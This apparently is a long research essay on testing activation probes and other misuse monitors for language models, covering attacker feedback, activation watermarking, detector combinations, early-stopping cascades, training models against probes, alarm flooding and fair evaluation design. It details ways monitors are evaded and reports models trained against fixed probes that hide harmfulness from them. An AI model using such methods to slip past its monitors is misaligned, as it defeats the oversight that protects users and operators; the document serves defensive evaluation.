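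*Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (Blandfort and Graham, 2025) also found that feedback helps attackers a lot. Blandfort and Graham had language models write high-stakes conversations that a probe would miss, and after each round told the models which attempts had worked and briefly why. When GPT-5 wrote the conversations, the probe missed 8% of the first batch and 64% of those in the later rounds. Kramár and colleagues had found almost no benefit from feedback in their trials at Google, but their attacker also had to get a harmful answer out of Gemini, whereas Blandfort and Graham's models had the much easier task of writing both sides of the conversation.

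An operator could hide the feedback from attackers by recording alarms without refusing requests. That suits spam or fraud investigations, where the operator can close an account later. It works poorly for guarding information about weapons, because the attacker has already received the answer.

A better option may be to watch for the attacker's search for inputs that fool the monitor. Davies and colleagues (2026) report that developing their attack set off many flags, and conclude that defenders need to monitor batches of traffic as well as single conversations. If a search sets off 2,000 flags and the operator suspends an account after 20, the attacker needs about 100 accounts. This makes finding a way past the monitor slower and more conspicuous, though the monitor is no harder to fool. It doesn't help against an attacker who can do the whole search on a private copy of the system.

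### A secret key

Aremu and colleagues apply to activation monitors the cryptographers' rule that only a key needs to stay secret. In activation watermarking, the operator uses a secret key to pick a random direction, then fine-tunes the model so that its activations point along that direction when it writes a harmful answer and the opposite way when it writes a harmless one. The training also penalises changes to the model's ordinary predictions, to preserve its abilities.

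To check an answer, the monitor compares the activation h at each token with the secret direction w:

cosine = (h · w) / (length of h × length of w)

The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For each token, the monitor adds up the cosines from the layers it reads. It then averages these sums over the answer, giving later tokens more weight because harmful answers tend to become more explicit as they go on. If the average is above the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

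An attacker who follows the same procedure with another key will get a different direction. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a text that lowers the score along one won't necessarily lower it along the other.

The table shows the percentage of harmful answers each monitor missed at a 1% false-alarm rate. One column is for an automated attack that ignored the monitor, and the other is for a version of the attack tuned against a stand-in for the monitor.

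| Monitor | Attack ignored the monitor | Attack tuned on a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, reads text | 90 | 85 |
| Qwen3Guard, reads text | 88 | 79 |
| Ordinary probe | 75 | 93 |
| Activation watermarking | 68 | 37 |

The main result that Aremu and colleagues report is a 53% reduction in missed answers, from 79% for the next-best monitor to 37%. But the watermark did better against the tuned attack than against the untuned one. An attacker with extra knowledge can always ignore it, so a sensible one would use the untuned version and get 68% of harmful answers through. Taking the worse column for each monitor, the watermark's 68% is about 23% lower than the next-best figure, 88%. That is a real improvement, though the monitor still misses two thirds of the answers. (These rates count only harmful answers, so they don't show how often each attack produced one.)

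Tuning against several keys at once didn't seem to help the attacker get past a detector with a new key. Of 1,000 candidate texts, 16 got past detectors with four different keys, and 6 of those 16 (38%) also got past a fifth. That rate is almost the same as with one key, but the sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from 18% to 61%.

A more serious limitation is that the attacker in these tests never found out whether the real monitor had raised an alarm. If the operator used the watermark to block answers, every refusal would reveal an alarm. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can query the detector, so their evidence supports using the watermark to log alarms silently, but not to block answers.

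The method also lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 80.1% on a coding benchmark and from 76.6% to 74.9% on school mathematics problems. A company selling a coding assistant might not accept that loss. A leaked key would also be expensive to replace, because the direction is built into the model's weights and the operator would have to fine-tune the model again.

### Combining detectors

Adding a second detector can make an attacker's job harder or easier, depending on how the operator combines them. Suppose detector A misses 10% of crafted attacks, detector B misses 20%, each has a 1% false-alarm rate, and their mistakes are unrelated:

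| Rule | What the attacker must do | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm if either detector fires | Fool both | 2% | 1.99% |
| Alarm only if both fire | Fool one | 28% | 0.01% |

A simple cascade works like the "only if both" rule, because an attack that fools the probe never reaches the more compute-intensive classifier. A low probe threshold reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

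Adding the detectors' scores together falls somewhere in between. NIST did this with face detectors, and Cunningham and colleagues did it with their probe and classifier. The attacker doesn't have to fool both detectors if they can push one score low enough to outweigh the other.

Biometric researchers found the same problem in systems that check both a face and a fingerprint. An impostor could pass by faking only one, though people had assumed that both would be necessary. Biggio, Fumera and Roli simulated a system that multiplied two likelihood ratios, each measuring how much better a scan fits the real person than a stranger. If a fake finger gives a ratio of 10,000 and the impostor's own face gives 1/50, the product is 200, which still favours the impostor.

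The threshold was set so that the system accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of strangers making no effort to deceive it. A stranger with a perfect copy of the user's face would get in 10% of the time, and one with a perfect copy of the fingerprint about 70% of the time, so an attacker could defeat this system with a single fake.

Nobody made any fakes for that test. The researchers simulated perfect copies by reusing the genuine users' own scores, and real fakes are usually worse. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, examined scores from fakes such as gelatin and silicone fingers, printed photos and 3D masks. The scores mostly fell between those of strangers and those of genuine users, in a pattern that depended on how the fakes were made. They modelled each fake's score as

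fake score = α × genuine score + (1 − α) × stranger's score

where α varies from one fake to another, from 0 for a useless fake to 1 for a perfect one. If the genuine score is 0.9, the stranger's is 0.1 and α is 0.6, the fake scores 0.58. Assuming perfect fakes can therefore exaggerate the danger and lead a designer to choose a rule that turns away too many genuine users.

Testers could simulate the equivalent of a perfect biometric fake by setting an activation probe's score to its minimum and checking whether the rest of the system still raises an alarm. This is an easy way to find out whether fooling the probe is enough to evade the whole system, but it can't show how likely an attacker is to succeed, because real text may lower the score only partly. The test also doesn't capture how the text affects other detectors. A fake finger has no effect on a face camera, but text detectors all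 read the same words, so one rewording might fool several of them, or fool one while alerting another.

*Activation Monitoring* reports that the mistakes of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated, which is a good reason to combine them. But the benefit can disappear when the attacks change. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives these block rates, in per cent, for the same 100 harmful requests to a small open model called Vicuna:

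| Safeguard | Plain requests | One attack text reused for all | Attacks optimised separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guard model | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Probe at a middle layer | 89 | 22 | 0 |
| Filter for improbable text | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the guard model and the probe made independent errors on plain requests, together they would miss only 0.2%. The probe catches none of the separately optimised attacks, so the pair would miss 4% of them, the same as the guard model alone. A cascade that used the same probe threshold to decide which inputs to pass to the guard model would block none of these attacks, because none would reach the guard model.

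On Llama-2, the same kind of probe blocked 49% of the separately optimised attacks, so its vulnerability varies a lot between models. The guard model did well on all three kinds of request, but that doesn't show how well it would resist an attack aimed at it.

### More computation for hard cases

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) presents a probe with a built-in cascade. The monitor starts with an ordinary linear probe and can then add terms that multiply the activation's numbers together. A second-order term contains products of pairs, such as x₁x₂, so the score can depend on two things occurring together. This could help with requests that are harmful only in a certain context, which a linear probe's weighted sum may handle badly. An activation of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million such pairs, so the monitor uses a compressed form instead of learning a separate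 weight for each.

They train one term at a time and leave the earlier terms unchanged, so the monitor can stop after any term and still give a usable score. It stops early if the probability of harm is close enough to 0 or 1. Suppose it stops when the probability is below 0.1 or above 0.9:

| Step | Ordinary hard case | Same case after the attacker lowers the linear score by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −1, probability 0.27, continue | −3, probability 0.05, stop as harmless |
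| Add second-order term (+1.5) | 0.5, probability 0.62, continue | Not computed |
| Add third-order term (+2) | 2.5, probability 0.92, alarm | Not computed |

In the right-hand column, the full calculation would have given a score of 0.5, which is a probability of 0.62. The monitor stops before finishing it because the attacker has made a hard case look easy. An operator can reduce the problem by letting the monitor stop early only when the probability is very low, or by running the full calculation on a random sample of the cases that look easy.

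Oldfield and colleagues tested the design on four models of up to 30 billion parameters. For some categories of harmful prompt, it was up to 10% more accurate than a linear probe. The version that stops early did about as well as the full one and, on average, used little more computation than a linear probe. Many of the test prompts were adversarial, but they came from a fixed public collection, so nobody had written them to fool this monitor. The design also averages activations over the whole prompt, so it could miss harmful passages in very long prompts, as Google's averaging probes did.

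Attackers can also try to make every case look hard. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, describes attacks on other early-stopping networks that removed 90 to 100% of the benefit of stopping early. This is a minor problem for a probe with extra terms, since even the full calculation takes little compute, but it matters more if the last stage is a language model.

### Training the model with its probes

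An operator can also leave the monitor unchanged and use it to train the model. Probes score the model's activations as it writes answers, and training pushes the activations towards those classified as harmless. The danger is that the model learns to produce activations that the probes classify as harmless without behaving any better.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that when the probes stayed fixed, the training penalty fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful answers and scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probes to follow the model's changing activations, harmful answers became much less common. In a separate experiment on honesty, a model's score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

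The researchers then trained new linear probes on the finished models to check whether the information was still readable:

| Property | AUROC before training | AUROC of new probes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.88–0.89 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98–0.99 |

So new probes could still detect both properties after the training. This doesn't mean an operator could keep using the old probe, and AUROC doesn't measure how many harmful answers the new probes would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate.

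The models trained for harmlessness explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and often produced garbled text or pretended to comply. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a recipe for chicken fajitas. Such answers are harmless, but they would be a problem if the model gave them to innocent questions. The honesty training didn't have this side effect.

Training of this kind might help against outside attackers by making the model less useful to them even when they fool the monitor. The models trained with updated probes resisted two standard kinds of attack better than the originals. But neither attack was adapted to the new training, so the researchers say the results can't establish that the models are secure.

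### Flooding the monitor with false alarms

An attacker may also want to trigger as many alarms as possible rather than avoid them. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) describes this problem in network security, where an attacker can send traffic that matches known attack patterns until analysts can no longer tell real attacks from false alarms.

Blandfort and Graham come closest to testing this on an activation monitor. They asked language models to write low-stakes conversations that their probe would flag as high-stakes. GPT-5 succeeded in 76% of attempts, with its success rate rising from 20% in the first batch to 88% in later rounds. Three weaker models succeeded in 6 to 18% of attempts. The probe's threshold was 0.5, and a higher threshold would presumably have been harder to trigger. A language model judged whether the conversations were really low-stakes,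 and the researchers disagreed with some of its judgments.

Text classifiers have the same weakness. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) reports that an attacker who knows the weights of Llama Guard 3 can plant a short, harmless-looking text that makes the classifier block more than 97% of legitimate requests.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a flood against a cascade that starts with an activation monitor, so we have to estimate the likely effects. In Anthropic's trial on real traffic, the probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, or 55,000 out of a million. If an attacker added 50,000 exchanges that all set off the probe to a million normal ones, the classifier would have to check 105,000. Its workload would rise by 91%, while total traffic would rise by only 5%. If every exchange set off the probe, the classifier would have about 18 times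 its normal work.

The second stage could need even more compute if it writes out its reasoning before deciding. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Shield to Target* that crafted content can make such monitors generate 13 to 63 times as much text as usual. If the operator limits the length of the reasoning, they must still decide what to do when a check reaches the limit. Allowing the request gives an attacker a way through, while blocking it lets the attacker shut out legitimate users. A probe avoids this particular problem because it does the same amount of computation for every token.

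Human reviewers are harder to add than computers, so a flood of false alarms can keep them from seeing real misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that operators choose a false-alarm rate according to how many cases they can review, and that most flagged traffic is harmless even without an attack. Suppose reviewers can handle 500 alarms a day and normally receive 500, 20 of them real. If a flood adds 2,000 false alarms and the reviewers pick cases at random, they will see about 4 of the 20 real ones.

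Reviewers may have little spare capacity even before an attacker tries to trigger false alarms. Gao set thresholds to give false alarms on 10% of tasks, but in one test without such an attack, the actual rate was 19 to 20%.

Reviewing the most suspicious cases first can help. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulated an overloaded auditor who checked automated decisions for bias. The auditor reached 66% of cases when it took them in order of arrival and 92% when it took the riskiest first. The share of biased decisions it caught rose from 56% to 79%, though this could be due to chance. Overload hardly changed its judgement on the cases it reviewed, so the main problem was the cases it never reached.

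But this only works if the risk scores are reliable. A flood may consist of harmless texts crafted to score highly, which would go to the front of the queue. Raising the threshold may not remove them either. If 3% of harmless conversations get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will have a false-alarm rate of at least 3%.

Flooding takes resources. *RADAMS* (2021) models fake attacks meant to distract security staff, and in its model the attacker's costs rise exponentially with the frequency of attacks, so beyond some point more attacks aren't worth it. Limits on each account would make flooding harder for someone who sends the texts directly. They would work much less well against someone who plants a text on a web page that many people's assistants read, because the alarms would then come from innocent users' accounts.

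## What would a fair test of an activation monitor include?

The published results don't allow a fair comparison between Google's probes and Anthropic's. Google reported a missed-attack rate for each type of attack, but its attackers made single attempts without seeing how the probe responded. Anthropic let people adapt their attacks but didn't separate the probe's misses from those of the rest of the system. A fair test would let attackers adapt and would report the probe's own miss rate for each type of attack. Most of the rules for such a test already exist in biometrics and machine learning.

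### Choosing the attacks

Testers should publish a list of attack types so that everyone knows what a result covers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole AI products. Its "Minimal Standard", written for the non-profit FAR.AI, covers 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. The team rewrote most of these before testing because companies tend to block the exact wording of well-known attacks. Someone testing a monitor can likewise publish the attack types and write new texts for each round.

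Testers should also keep some attack types secret so developers can't prepare for all of them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. If a monitor misses 2% of the listed attack types and 30% of the secret ones, much of its good score came from preparation. Testers can publish the secret types after each round and write new ones.

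A test report has to state who chose the attacks, because no test can include every attack and the same safeguards can look fairly good or terrible depending on who picks them. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million ways to combine their techniques, so they tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons. Among the random combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks against Grok 4.5 and 1.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the experts' combinations, the figures were 77% and 46%.

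Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which makes their test easy to repeat but also easier to pass. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that automated tests in general are broad and reproducible but poor at modelling the back-and-forth of real misuse. A fair test therefore needs a second stage, in which skilled people and programs attack the actual monitor for a fixed number of attempts. In their early work on probes that need little compute, Cunningham and colleagues warn readers to treat their accuracy figures with caution until someone has done this kind of testing.

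A fair test should report the miss rate for the worst attack type as well as the average, because attackers will copy whatever works. When a test covers many types, though, the worst rate is partly due to chance. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of attacks of every type, and the tester tries 100 types with 20 attacks each. There is about a two-in-three chance that at least one type will show a miss rate of 30% or more. Testers can correct for this by retesting the worst few types with new attacks and reporting the second result.

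### False alarms on real traffic

The false-alarm rate is best set using the operator's real traffic, since collections of tricky harmless prompts give a different rate. Cunningham and colleagues expected far more false alarms on one such collection, OR-Bench, than from ordinary users. These collections are still useful for measuring a separate false-alarm rate, because an average over all users can hide frequent false alarms for biologists or security engineers.

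Even a very low rate produces a lot of false alarms. Assume that a service handles a million exchanges a day, that ten of them are real attacks, and that the monitor flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones:

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

If the monitor catches eight of the ten attacks, it raises 1,008 alarms, and more than 99% of them are false. Catching all ten would barely change that. Reviewing one day's alarms at five minutes each would take 84 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0008%, 125 times lower than it is now.

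This calculation treats every exchange as a separate case. The reviewers' job would be easier if all eight detected attacks came from one account, because eight alarms in a day would stand out.

Real traffic isn't labeled, so some of the flagged exchanges will be attacks. When attacks are this rare, they barely change the measured rate. If the monitor flagged all ten, they would add only 0.001 percentage points to a rate of 0.1%.

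Sample size matters more. In a test with 1,000 harmless conversations, a monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise one false alarm on average. A monitor with a 0.3% rate would still have a one-in-five chance of raising no more than one. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 380,000 exchanges. That is less than half a day's traffic for this imaginary service, but far more than most researchers have. To avoid handing over customers' conversations in bulk, the operator could run the monitor on its own logs and let an outside auditor check the count.

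### Confidence bounds, outside testers and retests

A pass mark should apply to the top of the confidence interval for the attack success rate, not the measured rate. For example, the FIDO Alliance's stricter limit for attacks with fake fingers and faces is 7%, which a product meets if ten out of 150 attacks succeed. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 7%, the tester could allow only five successes, even if all 150 attempts were independent.

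When every attack in a test fails, it helps to report the least an attacker would probably have to spend to find a universal jailbreak by the same method, as Timm and colleagues do. In a simplified version, suppose each random attack costs $4 to try and none of 1,000 works. The success rate is then probably below 0.3%, so an attacker should expect to spend at least $4 / 0.003, or about $1,300. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both got a result of this kind. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker with a better method than picking attacks at random.

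A fair test needs outside testers because whoever runs it makes many choices that affect the score. For instance, when Google's researchers changed the weight they gave to missed attacks, the ranking of their monitors changed. They explained their reasons, but a company might prefer weights that favour the product it sells. In biometrics, the FIDO Alliance requires tests to be run by a laboratory it has accredited. An outside tester of monitors should fix the attack types, the threshold and the scoring before seeing any results.

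The result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Fine-tuning the model can weaken a probe even if the probe itself is unchanged, and a new model can be safer in some respects but less safe in others. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the number of expert-built universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to zero, but the number in each of the other four domains stayed about the same or rose. Testers can rerun saved attacks automatically after every update and bring back the human attackers for larger changes.

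A retest can be necessary even if the model hasn't changed. Britain's AI Security Institute lists newly discovered ways around safeguards among the outside developments that can affect what users get from a model. NIST (2026) also published a mathematical proof that it says supports continually monitoring and updating the security of AI systems.

### What counts as a successful attack

An attack succeeds against the whole system only if it gets past the monitor and any later checks, and the model then gives useful help with the harmful task. Suppose testers send 200 crafted requests to a system whose only check is the monitor:

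| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Monitor raises an alarm | 140 |
| Monitor passes it, model refuses | 25 |
| Monitor passes it, answer is wrong or too vague to use | 20 |
| Monitor passes it, answer is useful | 15 |

The monitor misses 60 of 200 attacks, or 30%, and 15 of the 200, or 7.5%, succeed against the whole system. A fair test reports both rates, because the miss rate alone would exaggerate the danger, particularly since disguising a request can make the model's answer worse, and the success rate alone would hide how much of the protection comes from the model's own refusals. If the operator switched to a model that gave useful answers to the 25 refused requests, the success rate would rise to 20% without any change in the monitor.

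The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends a similar approach. Testers evaluate the components separately, then combine the results into an estimate of how much the safeguards slow attackers down. They use that estimate to model how much real misuse the safeguards would prevent.

It is hard to judge whether an attacker got a useful answer. Google compared answers with those of a model without safety training, and Anthropic's bounty programme required answers to earn half the marks such a model earned. These methods measure how much of the model's ability the attacker recovered, but not how much more useful the answers were than a web search.

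Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks does include that comparison. Its example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw in December 2021, when supposedly no other tool could, would get a high rating for the attacker's gain. The same jailbreak would get zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic also lowers the rating if only some of the model's outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to tell which.

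The most direct evidence comes from trials that give one group of people the model and compare their performance with that of a group without it. Testers can't run a trial for every crafted text, so a practical compromise is to have a language model grade all the answers and have experts check a sample, including some that the language model judged useless.

### A scale for attackers

A success rate also depends on what the attacker had to work with. The Common Criteria's points for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment adapt quite easily to monitors, with computing budget in place of equipment. The points below are illustrative, and no standards body has adopted them:

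| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for an ordinary user, 3 for someone practised at testing language models, 6 for a specialist in attacks on machine learning, 8 for specialists in several fields |
| Knowledge of the monitor | 0 for none, 3 for its design, 7 for its training data, 11 for its weights |
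| Access | 1 for refusals only, 4 for live scores, 10 for activations |
| Computing budget | 0 for up to $1,000, 4 for up to $100,000, 7 for more |

Live scores get more points than refusals because a score shows an attacker whether each change helped, even when the attempt fails. For example, Czajka and Bowyer describe a method of fooling iris recognition that needed the system to report how close each attempt had come. At best, it produced a false match after about 1,400 rounds of adjustment.

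One hypothetical attacker is a single person who is good at using language models, works for a week from an ordinary account, knows nothing about the monitor and spends $200 on computing. Another is a group of specialists in machine learning and biology who work for three months, have obtained the monitor's training data and a feed of its live scores, and spend $50,000.

| Factor | Lone user | Funded group |
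|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 10 |
| Expertise | 3 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 7 |
| Access | 1 | 4 |
| Computing budget | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 33 |

On the Common Criteria's bands, the lone user is a "basic" attacker and the group is "beyond high". If a tester with the lone user's means fails to beat a monitor, that is almost no evidence that the group would fail too. So a test report should give both the lowest-rated attack that worked and the highest-rated one the testers tried.

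The points also have to reflect what is already public about the product. An attacker should get no points for knowing a monitor's design if the company has published it, or for reading an open model's activations, since anyone can do that.

Adding up the points assumes the factors are separate, which is only roughly true, since an attacker can use more computing to save time or make up for a lack of skill. The extra computing can be cheap. Timm and colleagues' random search cost an average of about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both too little to earn a point for computing.

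### Could biometric levels mislead?

A reasonable objection to rating monitors this way is that the rating can badly mislead customers. A certificate might say that a monitor "resists all but beyond-high attackers", but once the funded group's text leaks, anybody can reuse it, and the attack's rating falls from 33 to 1. On this view, testers should give the attacker everything, including the weights, and report only whether the monitor broke.

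Most monitors would probably fail such a test, but an operator would still have to choose one. Separate totals for finding an attack and for reusing it, as in the BEAT scheme for biometrics, would let the operator compare monitors without hiding the risk that an attack leaks.

Digital attacks are also easier to stop than physical fakes. The operator of a commercial model controls every copy of the monitor and can block a known text for all users at once, whereas a manufacturer can't easily replace the sensors in millions of phones. If 200 people a day use a leaked text, a fix after two days allows 400 uses, and a fix after 30 days allows 6,000. Testers could report an attack and time how long the operator takes to respond. The results might be uneven, since Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* describes companies that listen to reports but dispute how serious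 the problem is, set their own deadlines and don't guarantee a fix.

A second difference from biometric testing is harder to work around. Biometric testers know which fingers are fake because the laboratory made them, but monitor testers have no equivalent way to establish which requests are harmful. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5 puts hacking and exploit development in a category called "high-risk dual use", where the legitimate and harmful cases differ only in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A security engineer and a criminal could send exactly the same words, and no detector that reads only those words could classify both correctly.

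Biometrics partly shares this problem. A detector of fakes can't infer a person's intent, according to the definitions the FIDO Alliance uses. But someone testing a biometric detector normally knows the intent, while someone testing a misuse monitor often has to guess it.

When there is no definitive way to label a request as harmful or harmless, the best substitute is a written policy that several reviewers apply independently, with their disagreements published. Suppose a monitor flags 60 of 1,000 supposedly harmless security questions, and the reviewers disagree about whether 40 of those 60 are harmless. If all 40 are harmless, the false-alarm rate is 6%. If all 40 are harmful, it is 20 out of 960, or about 2%. Reporting that range is better than reporting a single rate based on one reviewer's labels.

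The last problem is that an AI company may replace its model before a laboratory has finished testing it, whereas a fingerprint sensor may stay on sale unchanged for years. A certificate would have to name the model version, the probe and the threshold, and lapse when any of them changed. Retesting after every change would be unworkable if every test needed months of human effort. But a computer can rerun saved attacks overnight, so the certificate could carry separate dates for the automated tests and the human ones.

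### What current guidance already covers

The European Union has gone furthest on outside testing. According to the European Commission, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the final version made independent external evaluation mandatory, after earlier talk of dropping it. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists two exemptions: a company can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it couldn't find a qualified evaluator. These rules cover a model's risks in general and aren't written for monitors.

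British guidance is more relevant but only advisory. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind, describe the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and then argue that all this is enough. Third parties should collect or check the evidence.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the American government's August 2026 framework as a voluntary scheme that measures what models can do. It doesn't measure how well a monitor stops people from using those capabilities. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House isn't releasing the framework publicly, so outside testers can't build on it.

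Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. They quote a company rule that red-teaming should reflect the access and resources of realistic attackers, but they also note the lack of a numerical threshold that safeguards must meet.

Several groups have published parts of such a test since then. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. MLCommons, an industry group, has a draft jailbreak benchmark that gives auditors the datasets, settings and logs of each run.

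| Part of a fair test | Where it already exists |
|---|---|
| Published attack list | Timm and colleagues |
| Attacks held back | Gray Swan, as its own practice |
| Harmless requests scored too | Artificial Analysis |
| Confidence bounds | Timm and colleagues |
| Independent testers | EU code, with exemptions; AI Security Institute, as advice |
| Regular retests | AI Security Institute, as advice; Timm and colleagues, as new models appear |
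| Worst attack type beside the average | Biometric standards |
| False-alarm rate fixed on real traffic | Some companies' own tests |

Attack potential has no agreed equivalent yet, though people are working on parts of one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a NIST draft intended to inform later standards, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in November. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it grades them by the capability they add, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. Those ratings describe how severe a successful attack is, but not how hard it was to find.

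None of this guidance appears to set a pass mark specifically for activation monitors. *Evaluating and Benchmarking Activation Monitors for Large Language Models*, an outline for a University of Oxford master's project, proposes to examine how probes fail and "possibly" to build standard tests for them.
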